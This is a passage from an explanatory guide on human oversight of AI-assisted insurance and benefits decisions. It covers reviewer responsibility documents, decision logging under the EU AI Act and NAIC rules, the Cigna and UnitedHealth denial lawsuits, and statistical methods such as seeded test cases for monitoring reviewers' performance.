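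| Escalation path | One doubtful file: medical director, same day. Same fault in two files: clinical safety lead, who can suspend the model and must inform the provider | She corrects the fault in her own files while it continues in everyone else's |
| Who answers for model faults | The insurer's head of claims answers to patients; the provider answers to the insurer under their contract | The last person to sign answers for them |
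| Date and version | 1 October 2026, model 4.2, screen 7; lapses after six months or when the model or screen changes | The test result may describe a different system |

The entry on test results needs to include both kinds of error and the number of cases. If an operator catches 8 of 10 errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Catching 80 of 100 would narrow that range to roughly 71% to 87%. The insurer should therefore use the first test to check for serious problems and add later results (the section on monitoring operators explains how to collect them).

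Suppose the insurer leaves the time entry blank. In November two of Dr Moss's colleagues leave, and her queue grows from 20 files a day to 60, which gives her seven minutes per file in a seven-hour day. She approves a denial for a stroke patient without reaching the therapist's note on page 31, which shows that the patient is still improving. An investigator who reads the document finds that Dr Moss had the full record, the power to approve the treatment and a decent test result. Dr Moss appears careless because the document doesn't show that she had too little time for a proper review. If the time entry had been filled in, the investigator would have seen that the insurer had exceeded its own limit for weeks and could have asked who allowed it.

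The authority entry can make the document meaningless in the same way. If Dr Moss needs the medical director's consent to approve a request, and the director's standing instruction is to follow the model, then Dr Moss is only an adviser, and the document should name the director as the decision-maker.

A complete document can also be untrue, so Dr Moss should sign only to confirm that the entries describe how she works, and the manager who controls her queue should sign to commit to keeping them accurate. It helps if she can hand back the 21st file of the day without asking permission, because the daily limit then has a practical effect. The document makes it harder to misrepresent her working conditions after an accident, but it does not bind a court or a medical board, and the log of individual decisions still has to show what she did in each case.

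### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examines how people assign blame when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a system's failure, even when the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

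One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close it, so the operators thought it had closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had given them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them in an emergency.

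The idea is useful because it directs attention to what the operator could control. But two well-chosen accidents can't show how often operators take blame that belongs to others. The idea also doesn't excuse an operator who could have prevented the harm but neglected to, as an accident in Arizona shows.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. An automated system was driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone behind the wheel to monitor it and take over if necessary.

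The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not predict her path correctly. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car's original collision-avoidance functions while its own system was driving.

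Vasquez was looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash. In its 2019 report, the NTSB identified the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, had crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona had supervised the testing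 of automated vehicles too lightly.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Tempe fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez could control whether she watched the road, which was her most important duty, so it was reasonable to hold her answerable for failing to do it. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task in which attention predictably fades, removed the colleague who might have noticed, and left most of the recordings unwatched. The NTSB found that both Vasquez and Uber contributed to the crash, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez. A responsibility document for her job would have had to state who checked that operators were watching the road,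 and before the crash almost nobody did.

### How jurors see a doctor who disagrees with AI

Most disputes about medical AI would reach a civil court, where in the United States a jury may decide whether the doctor was negligent. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI might affect that judgment in a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*. They asked 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist who was sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist's error was the same in each version of a case, but the AI's role varied.

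| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Participants were much harsher on a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI finding. They were not clearly more lenient toward a radiologist who had agreed with a wrong AI than toward one who had used no AI. In the brain bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false removed the extra blame for rejecting a correct finding. In the cancer case, the drop in blame was too small to distinguish from chance. An insurer or hospital that records the model's error rate in the responsibility document may therefore help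 its reviewers defend a reasonable override later.

In 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues found a related pattern in treatment decisions. They gave about 2,000 American adults cases in which a doctor received AI advice on a drug dose and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

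Participants in such experiments read a short summary and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, deliberate and follow a judge's instructions. The radiology study also covered only missed disease, so it can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false flag and sent a healthy patient for a risky biopsy. But doctors can become cautious without predicting verdicts accurately, and fear of a lawsuit gives them another reason not to override a model.

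### How far to hold the individual answerable

Accountability can improve attention. In a laboratory experiment from 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people who were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias on a simulated flight task. Accountability also gives a reviewer grounds to refuse bad working conditions, and gives a patient someone who must explain the decision. If no reviewer is accountable, an organisation can blame every error on "the system" and leave the patient to find out who is responsible.

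The case against punishing the reviewer is strongest where the reviewer can't change the cause of the error. Punishing Dr Moss for missing the therapist's note she had no time to read won't give the next reviewer more time, and it may let the insurer avoid hiring another reviewer. Reviewers who expect punishment may also stop reporting near misses, which the deployer needs in order to find faults in the model. For the same reason, US aviation regulators limit penalties for many kinds of unintentional violation when pilots report them. And if outsiders judge reviewers mainly by the outcome, the mock-juror results suggest that reviewers will face pressure to agree with the model, which is the behaviour that human review is supposed to prevent.

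These arguments conflict less once it is clear what the person is responsible for. In a 1999 review of accountability research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people tend to think more carefully when they must justify how they reached a decision than when they must justify only its result. A deployer can apply this by holding reviewers responsible for opening the record, weighing the evidence and giving their own reasons. Managers would be responsible for the workload, and the provider for the model's faults.

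An investigator should therefore start by checking whether the entries in the responsibility document were true on the day of the error. If Dr Moss had 20 minutes and the full record but signed without opening it, the failure is largely hers. If she had seven minutes, the insurer is accountable for the missed note, and the investigator still needs to check whether she reported the overload to someone who could reduce it.

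## Keeping records of human review

An investigator can find out how Dr Moss handled a file only if the insurer's software recorded it at the time. The responsibility document describes how she is supposed to work, while the review record for each decision shows what the model recommended, what the reviewer saw and did, and why. The record is good enough if an outsider, such as an appeals officer or an insurance examiner, can use it to reconstruct the decision months later.

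### What to store

This is what a full record might contain for the denial that Dr Moss approved in November without reaching the therapist's note on page 31.

| Part of the record | Entry for this denial |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Clinical record as it stood at 10:39 on 12 November 2026 (44 pages); treating doctor's request |
| Model version and rules | Model 4.2, screen 7; coverage policy of 1 July 2026; current productivity target |
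| Recommendation | Deny: "no recent functional progress" |
| What the reviewer opened | The request; pages 1 to 18 of the clinical record |
| First judgment | Not taken on this file |
| Final decision | Denied at 10:46 |
| Reason | "No progress documented since 2 November" |
| Time spent | Open for 7 minutes, active for 6; file 23 of 60 that day |
| Later reversal | Overturned on appeal, 18 November, because of the therapist's note on page 31 |

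An outsider can see that the note was in the file that morning, that Dr Moss did not open it, and that she had 37 more files to get through. Without the list of inputs, nobody could tell whether the note had arrived before or after her decision.

The software should store the recommendation itself, because running the model again may not reproduce it. A language model can give different answers to the same file, and the provider may have withdrawn the old version. If the system looks up documents before it answers, the record should also include those documents and the instructions the model received. If the reviewer makes a first judgment, the software should store that judgment with a timestamp before showing the model's output.

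Much of this information may be stored on the provider's servers. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary on the EDPS checklist, advises buyers to find out which logs they will get, whether they can reconstruct the decision path, and whether the system records the reasons for overrides. A deployer has more power to insist on these features before signing the contract.

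### The legal minimum

The EU's AI Act requires much less than this. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. The Article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. So a benefits office could probably comply with logs that don't show whether anyone opened the claimant's file.

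Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. These duties take effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028.

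A six-month retention period can be too short for someone who appeals late or goes to court. Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so a court might learn how a model was designed but not what it recommended for the person suing. A deployer would be wise to keep each review record until the last deadline for an appeal or lawsuit has passed.

In the United States, state regulators supervise most insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement is a set of optional questionnaires that examiners use under their existing powers. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that it is not a certification, a rating system or a new insurance law. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026, and Mondaq expects insurers elsewhere to face the same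 questions.

Version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) published for comment on 31 August, has four exhibits. Exhibit A covers the number of AI systems and models in each area of an insurer's business. Exhibit B covers governance. For systems that directly affect consumers, the insurer must say whether a human is in the loop, whether volumes are high, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. Exhibit C covers high-risk models, including each one's version number, limitations and last test date, and whether it automates a decision, suggests one or only supplies information. Exhibit D covers the data. No exhibit includes a request for the log of an individual decision, although states can add questions.

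The NAIC has since revised the text twice. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), examiners using version 7.0 should consider whether reviewers are qualified and have real authority to reverse a decision, whether overrides happen and are recorded, and whether measures such as override and escalation rates show that the review works. The new version pairs questions with requests for supporting documents, so that examiners don't have to rely on an insurer's description alone. The NAIC working group planned to present it for adoption at a meeting on 14–17 November 2026. Legal 500's article is dated the day after the meeting but still describes adoption as planned, so an insurer should confirm the status with the NAIC before treating version 7.0 as final.

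Insurers may struggle to produce the documents. Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best told the working group in August that when he asks about governance, the most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. Most insurers tell him this in conversation, and he has seen little written evidence. He thinks an insurer should be able to show an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. This is a modest requirement, because one example shows only that an override is possible.

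### Cigna and PxDx

The best-known dispute about review records concerns PxDx, a process that the American health insurer Cigna uses for common, inexpensive tests and treatments. In 2023 ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Members who then sued in California allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that PxDx picks out treatments that don't match preset criteria, and that doctors deny payment for them in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes an allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month.

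If these figures are right, the doctors can't have read each claim individually. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, all the doctors together spent 100 hours on 300,000 denials over two months. A director who did nothing else for 20 eight-hour days would have less than ten seconds for each of 60,000 claims. A doctor who spends ten minutes on a list of 500 claims and approves them all with one click also averages 1.2 seconds per claim, so the average doesn't show that anyone looked at each claim for that long.

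Cigna disputes the account and has called the ProPublica report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. It admits using PxDx to facilitate payment and to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

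That admission matters because the time a review needs depends on the question. A doctor who only has to confirm that a diagnosis code is missing from a list may need a few seconds, and opening the patient's file would not change the answer. But a few seconds cannot be enough if the health plan or the law promises an individual clinical judgment, as laws that reserve denials for clinicians do.

On 31 March 2025 a federal court allowed the case against Cigna to proceed, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). According to Cigna's answer, the court dismissed all claims by three of the six plaintiffs, and the remaining plaintiffs' claim under the provision for recovering benefits. The court did not find that Cigna's doctors had denied insurance claims without reading them, because at this stage a court considers only whether the allegations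 would support a legal claim if they were true.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million members. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, so the central question of whether the doctors' review was adequate is still open.

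The case also shows why a record should name the process behind each decision. Medical Economics (2023) quotes Cigna's early statement that it could not confirm PxDx had affected the first two plaintiffs "at all". The lawsuit covers claims going back to July 2019, and Cigna's witnesses are testifying in 2026. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted most of the relevant ones before anyone sued.

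### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, is about how closely staff followed its predictions. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, which was filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

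The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed such denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. The lawsuit uses that reversal rate as the tool's error rate, which is the source of the widely quoted "90% error rate". Out of 10,000 denials, those figures would give 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving the other 9,980 denials unchecked. The error rate across all denials could be much lower than 90% if patients appeal mainly when their case is strong.

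According to the newsletter, private Medicare plans as a whole denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and the plans overturned more than 80% of those. The plans therefore reversed at least 300,000 denials, nearly one in ten. The figures do not show how many of the rest were correct, and they cover denials made with and without a model. Some reversals result from new evidence rather than a mistake in the original review, so a record should give the reason for each reversal.

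According to the newsletter, internal documents show that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average, staff who gave one patient extra days would have had to shorten other stays to meet the target. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions. Recording every patient's predicted and approved days, along with the target in force at the time, would help test both accounts. If approved stays almost never differed from the prediction, that would be hard to reconcile with independent clinical judgment.

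In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed, because federal law did not bar the argument that UnitedHealth had broken its own promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, in the latest significant ruling the newsletter describes, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information about how nH Predict was built, whether it was meant to replace doctors, and who was on UnitedHealth's AI review board. Neither ruling decides whether the tool or its users wrongly denied care.

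### Reading the logs of two reviewers

A deployer can learn a lot from its own logs without a lawsuit. In this invented example, two reviewers at the same insurer check proposed denials of rehabilitation. Each works seven-hour shifts, and a typical file has about 40 pages.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials closed per shift | 400 | 60 |
| Median time per file | 6 seconds | 5 minutes |
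| Override rate | 0.3% | 4% |
| Files in 20 shifts | 8,000 | 1,200 |
| Overrides in 20 shifts | 24 | 48 |

A median of 6 seconds means that A closed at least 200 files per shift in 6 seconds or less, which is too fast to read 40 pages. Even if she uses another program for reading and the review screen only to enter her decisions, 400 files in seven hours leave an average of 63 seconds per file. She cannot have read the files, so her signature is no evidence that a person assessed these patients' cases. The insurer should also find out who assigned her 400 files.

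The logs don't prove that A's decisions are wrong. If the model wrongly proposes denial in 5% of cases, 400 of her 8,000 files contain an error. Depending on how many of her 24 overrides were right, she made between 376 and 424 wrong decisions. Her accuracy is therefore about 95%, and nearly all of it comes from the model.

B had time to read at least part of each file, but her decisions could still be wrong. At the same 5% error rate, 60 of her 1,200 files contain an error. If all 48 of her overrides are right, she leaves 12 wrong decisions and is 99% accurate. If all 48 are wrong, she leaves 108 and is 91% accurate, which is worse than A.

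The insurer needs independent answers to tell which is closer to the truth. It could ask two specialists, who see neither the model's recommendation nor B's decision, to judge all 48 overridden files and a random 200 of the 1,152 in which she agreed with the model. Suppose they find that 36 of the overrides were right and 12 were wrong, and that 4 of the 200 agreed denials were wrong. That suggests about 23 wrong denials among all 1,152, so B made about 35 errors and was about 97% accurate. She caught 36 of the model's estimated 59 errors.

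Four errors in 200 is a small number, so the true count of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 58, and B's accuracy could be as low as 94%. Her improvement on the model does not depend on that count. She corrected 36 decisions and spoiled 12, a net gain of 24. The insurer can therefore learn whether a reviewer improves on the model by checking only the overrides, but to measure her accuracy it also has to check the files in which she agreed with the model.

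Before comparing the two reviewers, the insurer should check how it assigns the files. If B receives the complicated ones, the model's error rate may be higher in her queue. Access logs would show whether she opened the clinical record in her five minutes or stayed on the model's summary. Seeded cases would measure how many errors she catches. The next section covers how to use them to track reviewers over time.

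### How records mislead

Recorded review times can be wrong. Many systems measure the time from when a file opens to when it closes, so a file left open over lunch counts as a long review. A reviewer who knows that managers look for short times can open ten files at once and let the timers run. If the recorded times for a seven-hour shift add up to eleven hours, the software is counting overlapping or idle screens. Measuring active time, such as scrolling and opening documents, helps, but it misses time spent thinking or on the phone. A manager should use either figure to choose which files to check, not to judge how carefully they were reviewed.

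Written reasons can be just as uninformative. If the same sentence appears in 300 denials, the reviewer may have pasted it, although standard wording is reasonable when the ground for denial is the same. A reason that cites a fact specific to the patient, and the page it came from, is better evidence that the reviewer read the file. It is still weak evidence if software drafted the text, because a language model can write a specific and fluent reason for every denial, and the reviewer may only have clicked "accept". The record should therefore show whether the reviewer or the software drafted the reason, and what the reviewer changed.

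The problem is more serious when the log is accurate but the data behind it have changed. Knight writes that most health plans can produce a log entry showing that someone looked at a case, but far fewer can show the exact data, rules and recommendation as they stood at the time. Her estimate of how common this is needs independent support, but the earlier example of a fraud model that used another person's income shows how it can happen. The benefits office might correct the income in March and hear the claimant's appeal in May. By then the file would show the right income, and the refusal would look like the reviewer's mistake.

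The record needs to show both the date on a document and the date it became available to the reviewer. A payslip dated 3 November may reach the office on 20 November, after a reviewer has refused the claim for lack of evidence. If the record shows only the first date, anyone who opens the file in January may conclude that the reviewer ignored the payslip.

The system that stores review records should add new entries without overwriting old ones, including when the outcome changes. If the software replaces "denied" with "approved" after a successful appeal, the original error disappears from the deployer's statistics, and reviewers who made many errors look the same as those who made few.

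### The reviewers' privacy

A log of what a reviewer opened, and for how long, also records an employee's behaviour. The GDPR requires an employer to have a legal basis for collecting this data, tell staff about it, and collect only what the purpose requires. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect a man whose employer had monitored his private messages at work. The national courts had not established, among other things, whether the employer had told him in advance about the extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. In Germany, an employer with a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff performance.

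A deployer that uses software to evaluate its reviewers may take on further duties, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. For example, an insurer that used a machine-learning model to find careless reviewers in its logs could have a second high-risk system to oversee, and would then have to tell the reviewers and their representatives before using it.

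The review software can log which documents Dr Moss opened and when she decided, without tracking what she does in other programs. Nothing in her record requires a webcam, a keystroke log or a recording of her screen. The insurer can keep the record for as long as a patient can appeal, and delete the detailed activity data behind it earlier, once any legally required retention period has ended. Routine reports can cover the whole team, with named records opened only for an appeal, a complaint or an agreed check.

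Reviewers should also be able to see their own records and add corrections, such as a note that a file stayed open while they phoned the treating doctor. They have a strong interest in accurate records. For example, the entry "file 23 of 60" is Dr Moss's best evidence that the insurer broke its own limit of 20 files a day.

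## Monitoring operators' performance in service

Review records describe single decisions. To judge reviewers' work over months, a manager may use the override rate, which the software can calculate without anyone establishing the right answers. This makes the rate convenient but also a poor measure of whether the reviewers are right.

### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose reviewers override 2% of the model's recommendations. The model may be so good that only 2% need changing, or the reviewers may be missing most of its errors. If the model is wrong in a share e of cases, and reviewers catch a share d of its errors and overturn a share f of its right outputs, the override rate is

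e × d + (1 − e) × f.

The log gives the total but not e, d or f, and very different teams can produce the same total.

| Per 10,000 cases | Model's errors | Errors caught | Right outputs overturned | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewers | 200 | 200 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewers | 1,000 | 180 | 20 | 2% | 840 |
| Very good model, overactive reviewers | 100 | 50 | 150 | 2% | 200 |

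The overactive reviewers double the number of errors. A minimum override rate would encourage this, because reviewers could meet it by overturning correct outputs at random.

A sudden change in the override rate is more useful than its level. If the rate falls from 4% to 1% while the model and the mix of cases stay the same, the reviewers have probably changed how they work. The manager still needs other measures to find out whether the reviewers now miss more errors or make fewer needless overrides.

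### Measures that need a right answer

Checking overrides against an independent answer shows whether reviewers improve on the model, as in the earlier example of a reviewer who corrected 36 decisions and made 12 correct ones wrong. Appeals supply some of these answers without extra checking, but claimants appeal refusals and rarely complain about approvals. A manager who scores reviewers by successful appeals therefore rewards them for approving everything.

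A colleague can find errors that reviewers accepted by deciding a random sample of files without seeing the model's recommendation or the first decision. This blind second reading is slow because few errors remain. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, about six in every 1,000 files still contain one, so 500 second readings would find around three. That may be enough to follow a whole team over a year, but not to rate one person. Breast screening has the same difficulty. *Look how far we have come* reports about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in rich countries, and notes that audits of routine work can take several years to classify a reader's performance.

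Managers can also have two reviewers judge the same files separately and count how often they agree. When overrides are rare, the raw agreement rate overstates their consistency, because two people who each override a random 2% of files would still agree on 96% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If both reviewers override 2% of files and agree on 98%, kappa is only 0.49.

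Agreement between reviewers is more useful for finding unclear rules than for measuring accuracy, since two reviewers who approve everything always agree. If reviewers agree on most claims but disagree on those with irregular earnings, the office should check its guidance on earnings before it blames the reviewers.

Seeded cases give an answer sooner, because the deployer knows which outputs are wrong and decides how many of them each reviewer meets.

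### Fictitious weapons in real baggage

Airports have long used seeded cases to monitor baggage screeners. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

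The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each. Each library held roughly 250 threats, shown from four angles, and at least 600 of its images were of bombs. The software chose the threat and its position at random and aimed to project one onto 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was fictitious. If it was not, staff searched the bag. If it was, the software removed it and the screener examined the same bag again, which addresses part of the danger that led AESIA to restrict planted errors to test environments.

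A screener's score is their hit rate, the share of projected threats they detect. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold. Many must also recertify before they return to screening. Some airports attach rewards or penalties to the score.

Random selection means that one screener may get harder images than another. Buser and colleagues therefore measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners and not luck. They split each screener's results into two comparable halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have reliability

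k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

This formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, fitted the airport's data well. In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.8 required 159 projections, and 0.9 required 357. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the screener.

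The number of projections needed then roughly doubled. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 projections, and 82% of screeners saw fewer than that. A reliability of 0.9 required 728, which no screener saw. Average hit rates had risen to around 90%, so the scores were bunched near the top and distinguished less well between screeners. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognize the images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. The data can't separate these explanations. The researchers advise replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

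To see whether the scores predict real detection, researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding an item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Earlier evidence was less clear. One study found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one data set and none in another.

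The scores can therefore rank screeners, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would find. Hit rates were higher for projected threats than in the covert tests. Screeners at another airport judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic, and some screeners recognise the projections because they look artificial. The system also gave no usable false-alarm rate, because many rejected bags contain too much liquid or a laptop that should have been taken out.

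An insurer or benefits office could use this design by adding old claims to the queue, each with a known answer and a deliberately wrong recommendation. The software would identify each test claim to the reviewer after the decision and block any letter from going out. Five reviewers who complete 350 real reviews a day handle 70 each. If the office added test claims equal to 2.9% of that workload, each reviewer would see about two a day and reach 100 in ten weeks. The office would spend the time of about ten reviews a day on them.

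### PERFORMS

British breast screening tests its readers openly, outside their normal queue. Every screening reader in the UK must take part in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), which issues a set of 60 cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*).

In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) report that screening centres contribute anonymised mammograms, from which the organisers and a panel of radiologists with more than 20 years' experience pick difficult ones for each set. Biopsy results confirm the cancers, and a normal follow-up after three years confirms that a woman did not have cancer. The sets contain far more cancers than a reader would normally see. In ten sets from 2012 to 2023, 27% of the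 breasts contained cancer.

Readers view the cases at work, on the systems they normally use. They rate each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant) and mark anything suspicious. A rating of 3 or more means they would recall the woman for further tests. The main scores are the share of cancers recalled and the share of healthy cases returned to routine screening. Across the ten sets, the average reader recalled 87.5% of the breasts with cancer and cleared 79.2% of the others. Because PERFORMS scores both, a reader can't do well by recalling everyone, as a screener could if scored only on hit rate.

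Breast imaging readers who score far below their colleagues on a test set count as outliers. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025), in *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, found that 2.7% of readers in an international screening trial had extremely low cancer detection and 1.8% had extremely low rates of correctly clearing healthy women. PERFORMS is an educational scheme, so a low score is best treated as grounds for extra training and a check of the reader's routine results. The organisers can also design a test set to address a common weakness. In October 2021 they offered an optional set on features that do not need a recall, because false recalls were rising.

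There is positive but modest evidence that PERFORMS scores predict real performance. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020) reports that outliers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in routine screening, while other readers found 7.9. For someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, the minimum in the national programme, the difference is three or four cancers. A manuscript of the same study, *Relationship Between Mammography Readers Real-life Performance*, gives correlations of 0.15 to 0.26 between test scores and routine results. When squared, these correlations show that the test accounts for only about 2% to 7% of the variation between readers.

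The correlation is weak partly because routine results are noisy. A reader who finds about 40 cancers a year could easily find 34 or 46 the next year by chance alone. Even so, the correlation is too weak to justify taking a reader off screening after one poor test-set result.

An announced test measures how well people perform when they concentrate, while seeded cases come closer to measuring how they perform in routine work. Evans and colleagues found that the gap between the two can be large for radiologists. A reviewer who does badly on both measures may need training. One who passes the test but misses seeded errors evidently has the skill, so the manager should look at the queue, the screen and the time allowed.

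### Twenty-six out of forty

Suppose a reviewer catches 26 of 40 seeded model errors, or 65%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 50% to 78%, so her long-run catch rate could be 60% or 75%.

On average, a 60% reviewer catches 24 of 40 errors and a 75% reviewer catches 30, but either count commonly varies by three through chance. The chance of catching exactly 26 is 10.6% for the 60% reviewer and 4.9% for the 75% reviewer, so the weaker reviewer is only about twice as likely to get this result. If four in five of the office's reviewers are at 75% and the rest are at 60%, the chance that this reviewer is a weak one rises from 20% to 35%, so she is still more likely to be one of the better reviewers.

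To set a trigger for retraining, the deployer has to choose an acceptable detection rate and an unacceptable one, and decide how often it will tolerate retraining an operator who performs acceptably or failing to retrain one who doesn't. For example, it might treat 75% as acceptable and 60% as unacceptable.

| Seeded errors | Retrain if the reviewer catches | 75% reviewers retrained needlessly | 60% reviewers who escape |
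|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 or fewer | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | 67 or fewer | about 5% | about 6% |

In an office with 40 reviewers at 75% and ten at 60%, the 40-case trigger would send about four of the good reviewers and eight of the weak ones to retraining, so a third of those retrained would not need it. If the office ran a fresh 40-case test every month, a 75% reviewer would have a 73% chance of being retrained needlessly at least once within a year.

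A more sensible rule uses the 40 cases as a warning. If a reviewer catches 26 or fewer, the manager checks her workload and extends the test to 100 seeded errors, then orders retraining if she catches 67 or fewer in total. About a fifth of reviewers who catch 60% of errors would not trigger the warning, so the office has to repeat the exercise. The office does not need to wait for 100 cases if the result is extreme, such as 20 or fewer caught out of 40. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors would score that low less than once in 1,000 tests.

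This arithmetic holds only if the seeds resemble the model's real errors. The participants tested by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of swapped digits and similar slips but only 31% of rule errors. They would score 72% on a set with four slips for every rule error, and about 57% on an even mix. A deployer should therefore draw seeds from errors that appeals and second readings have uncovered, use the same mix for every operator, and report the detection rate for each kind of error separately.

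The set also needs outputs known to be right, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation would catch all 40 errors. PERFORMS includes healthy women for the same reason.

### Whether reviewers lose their own skill

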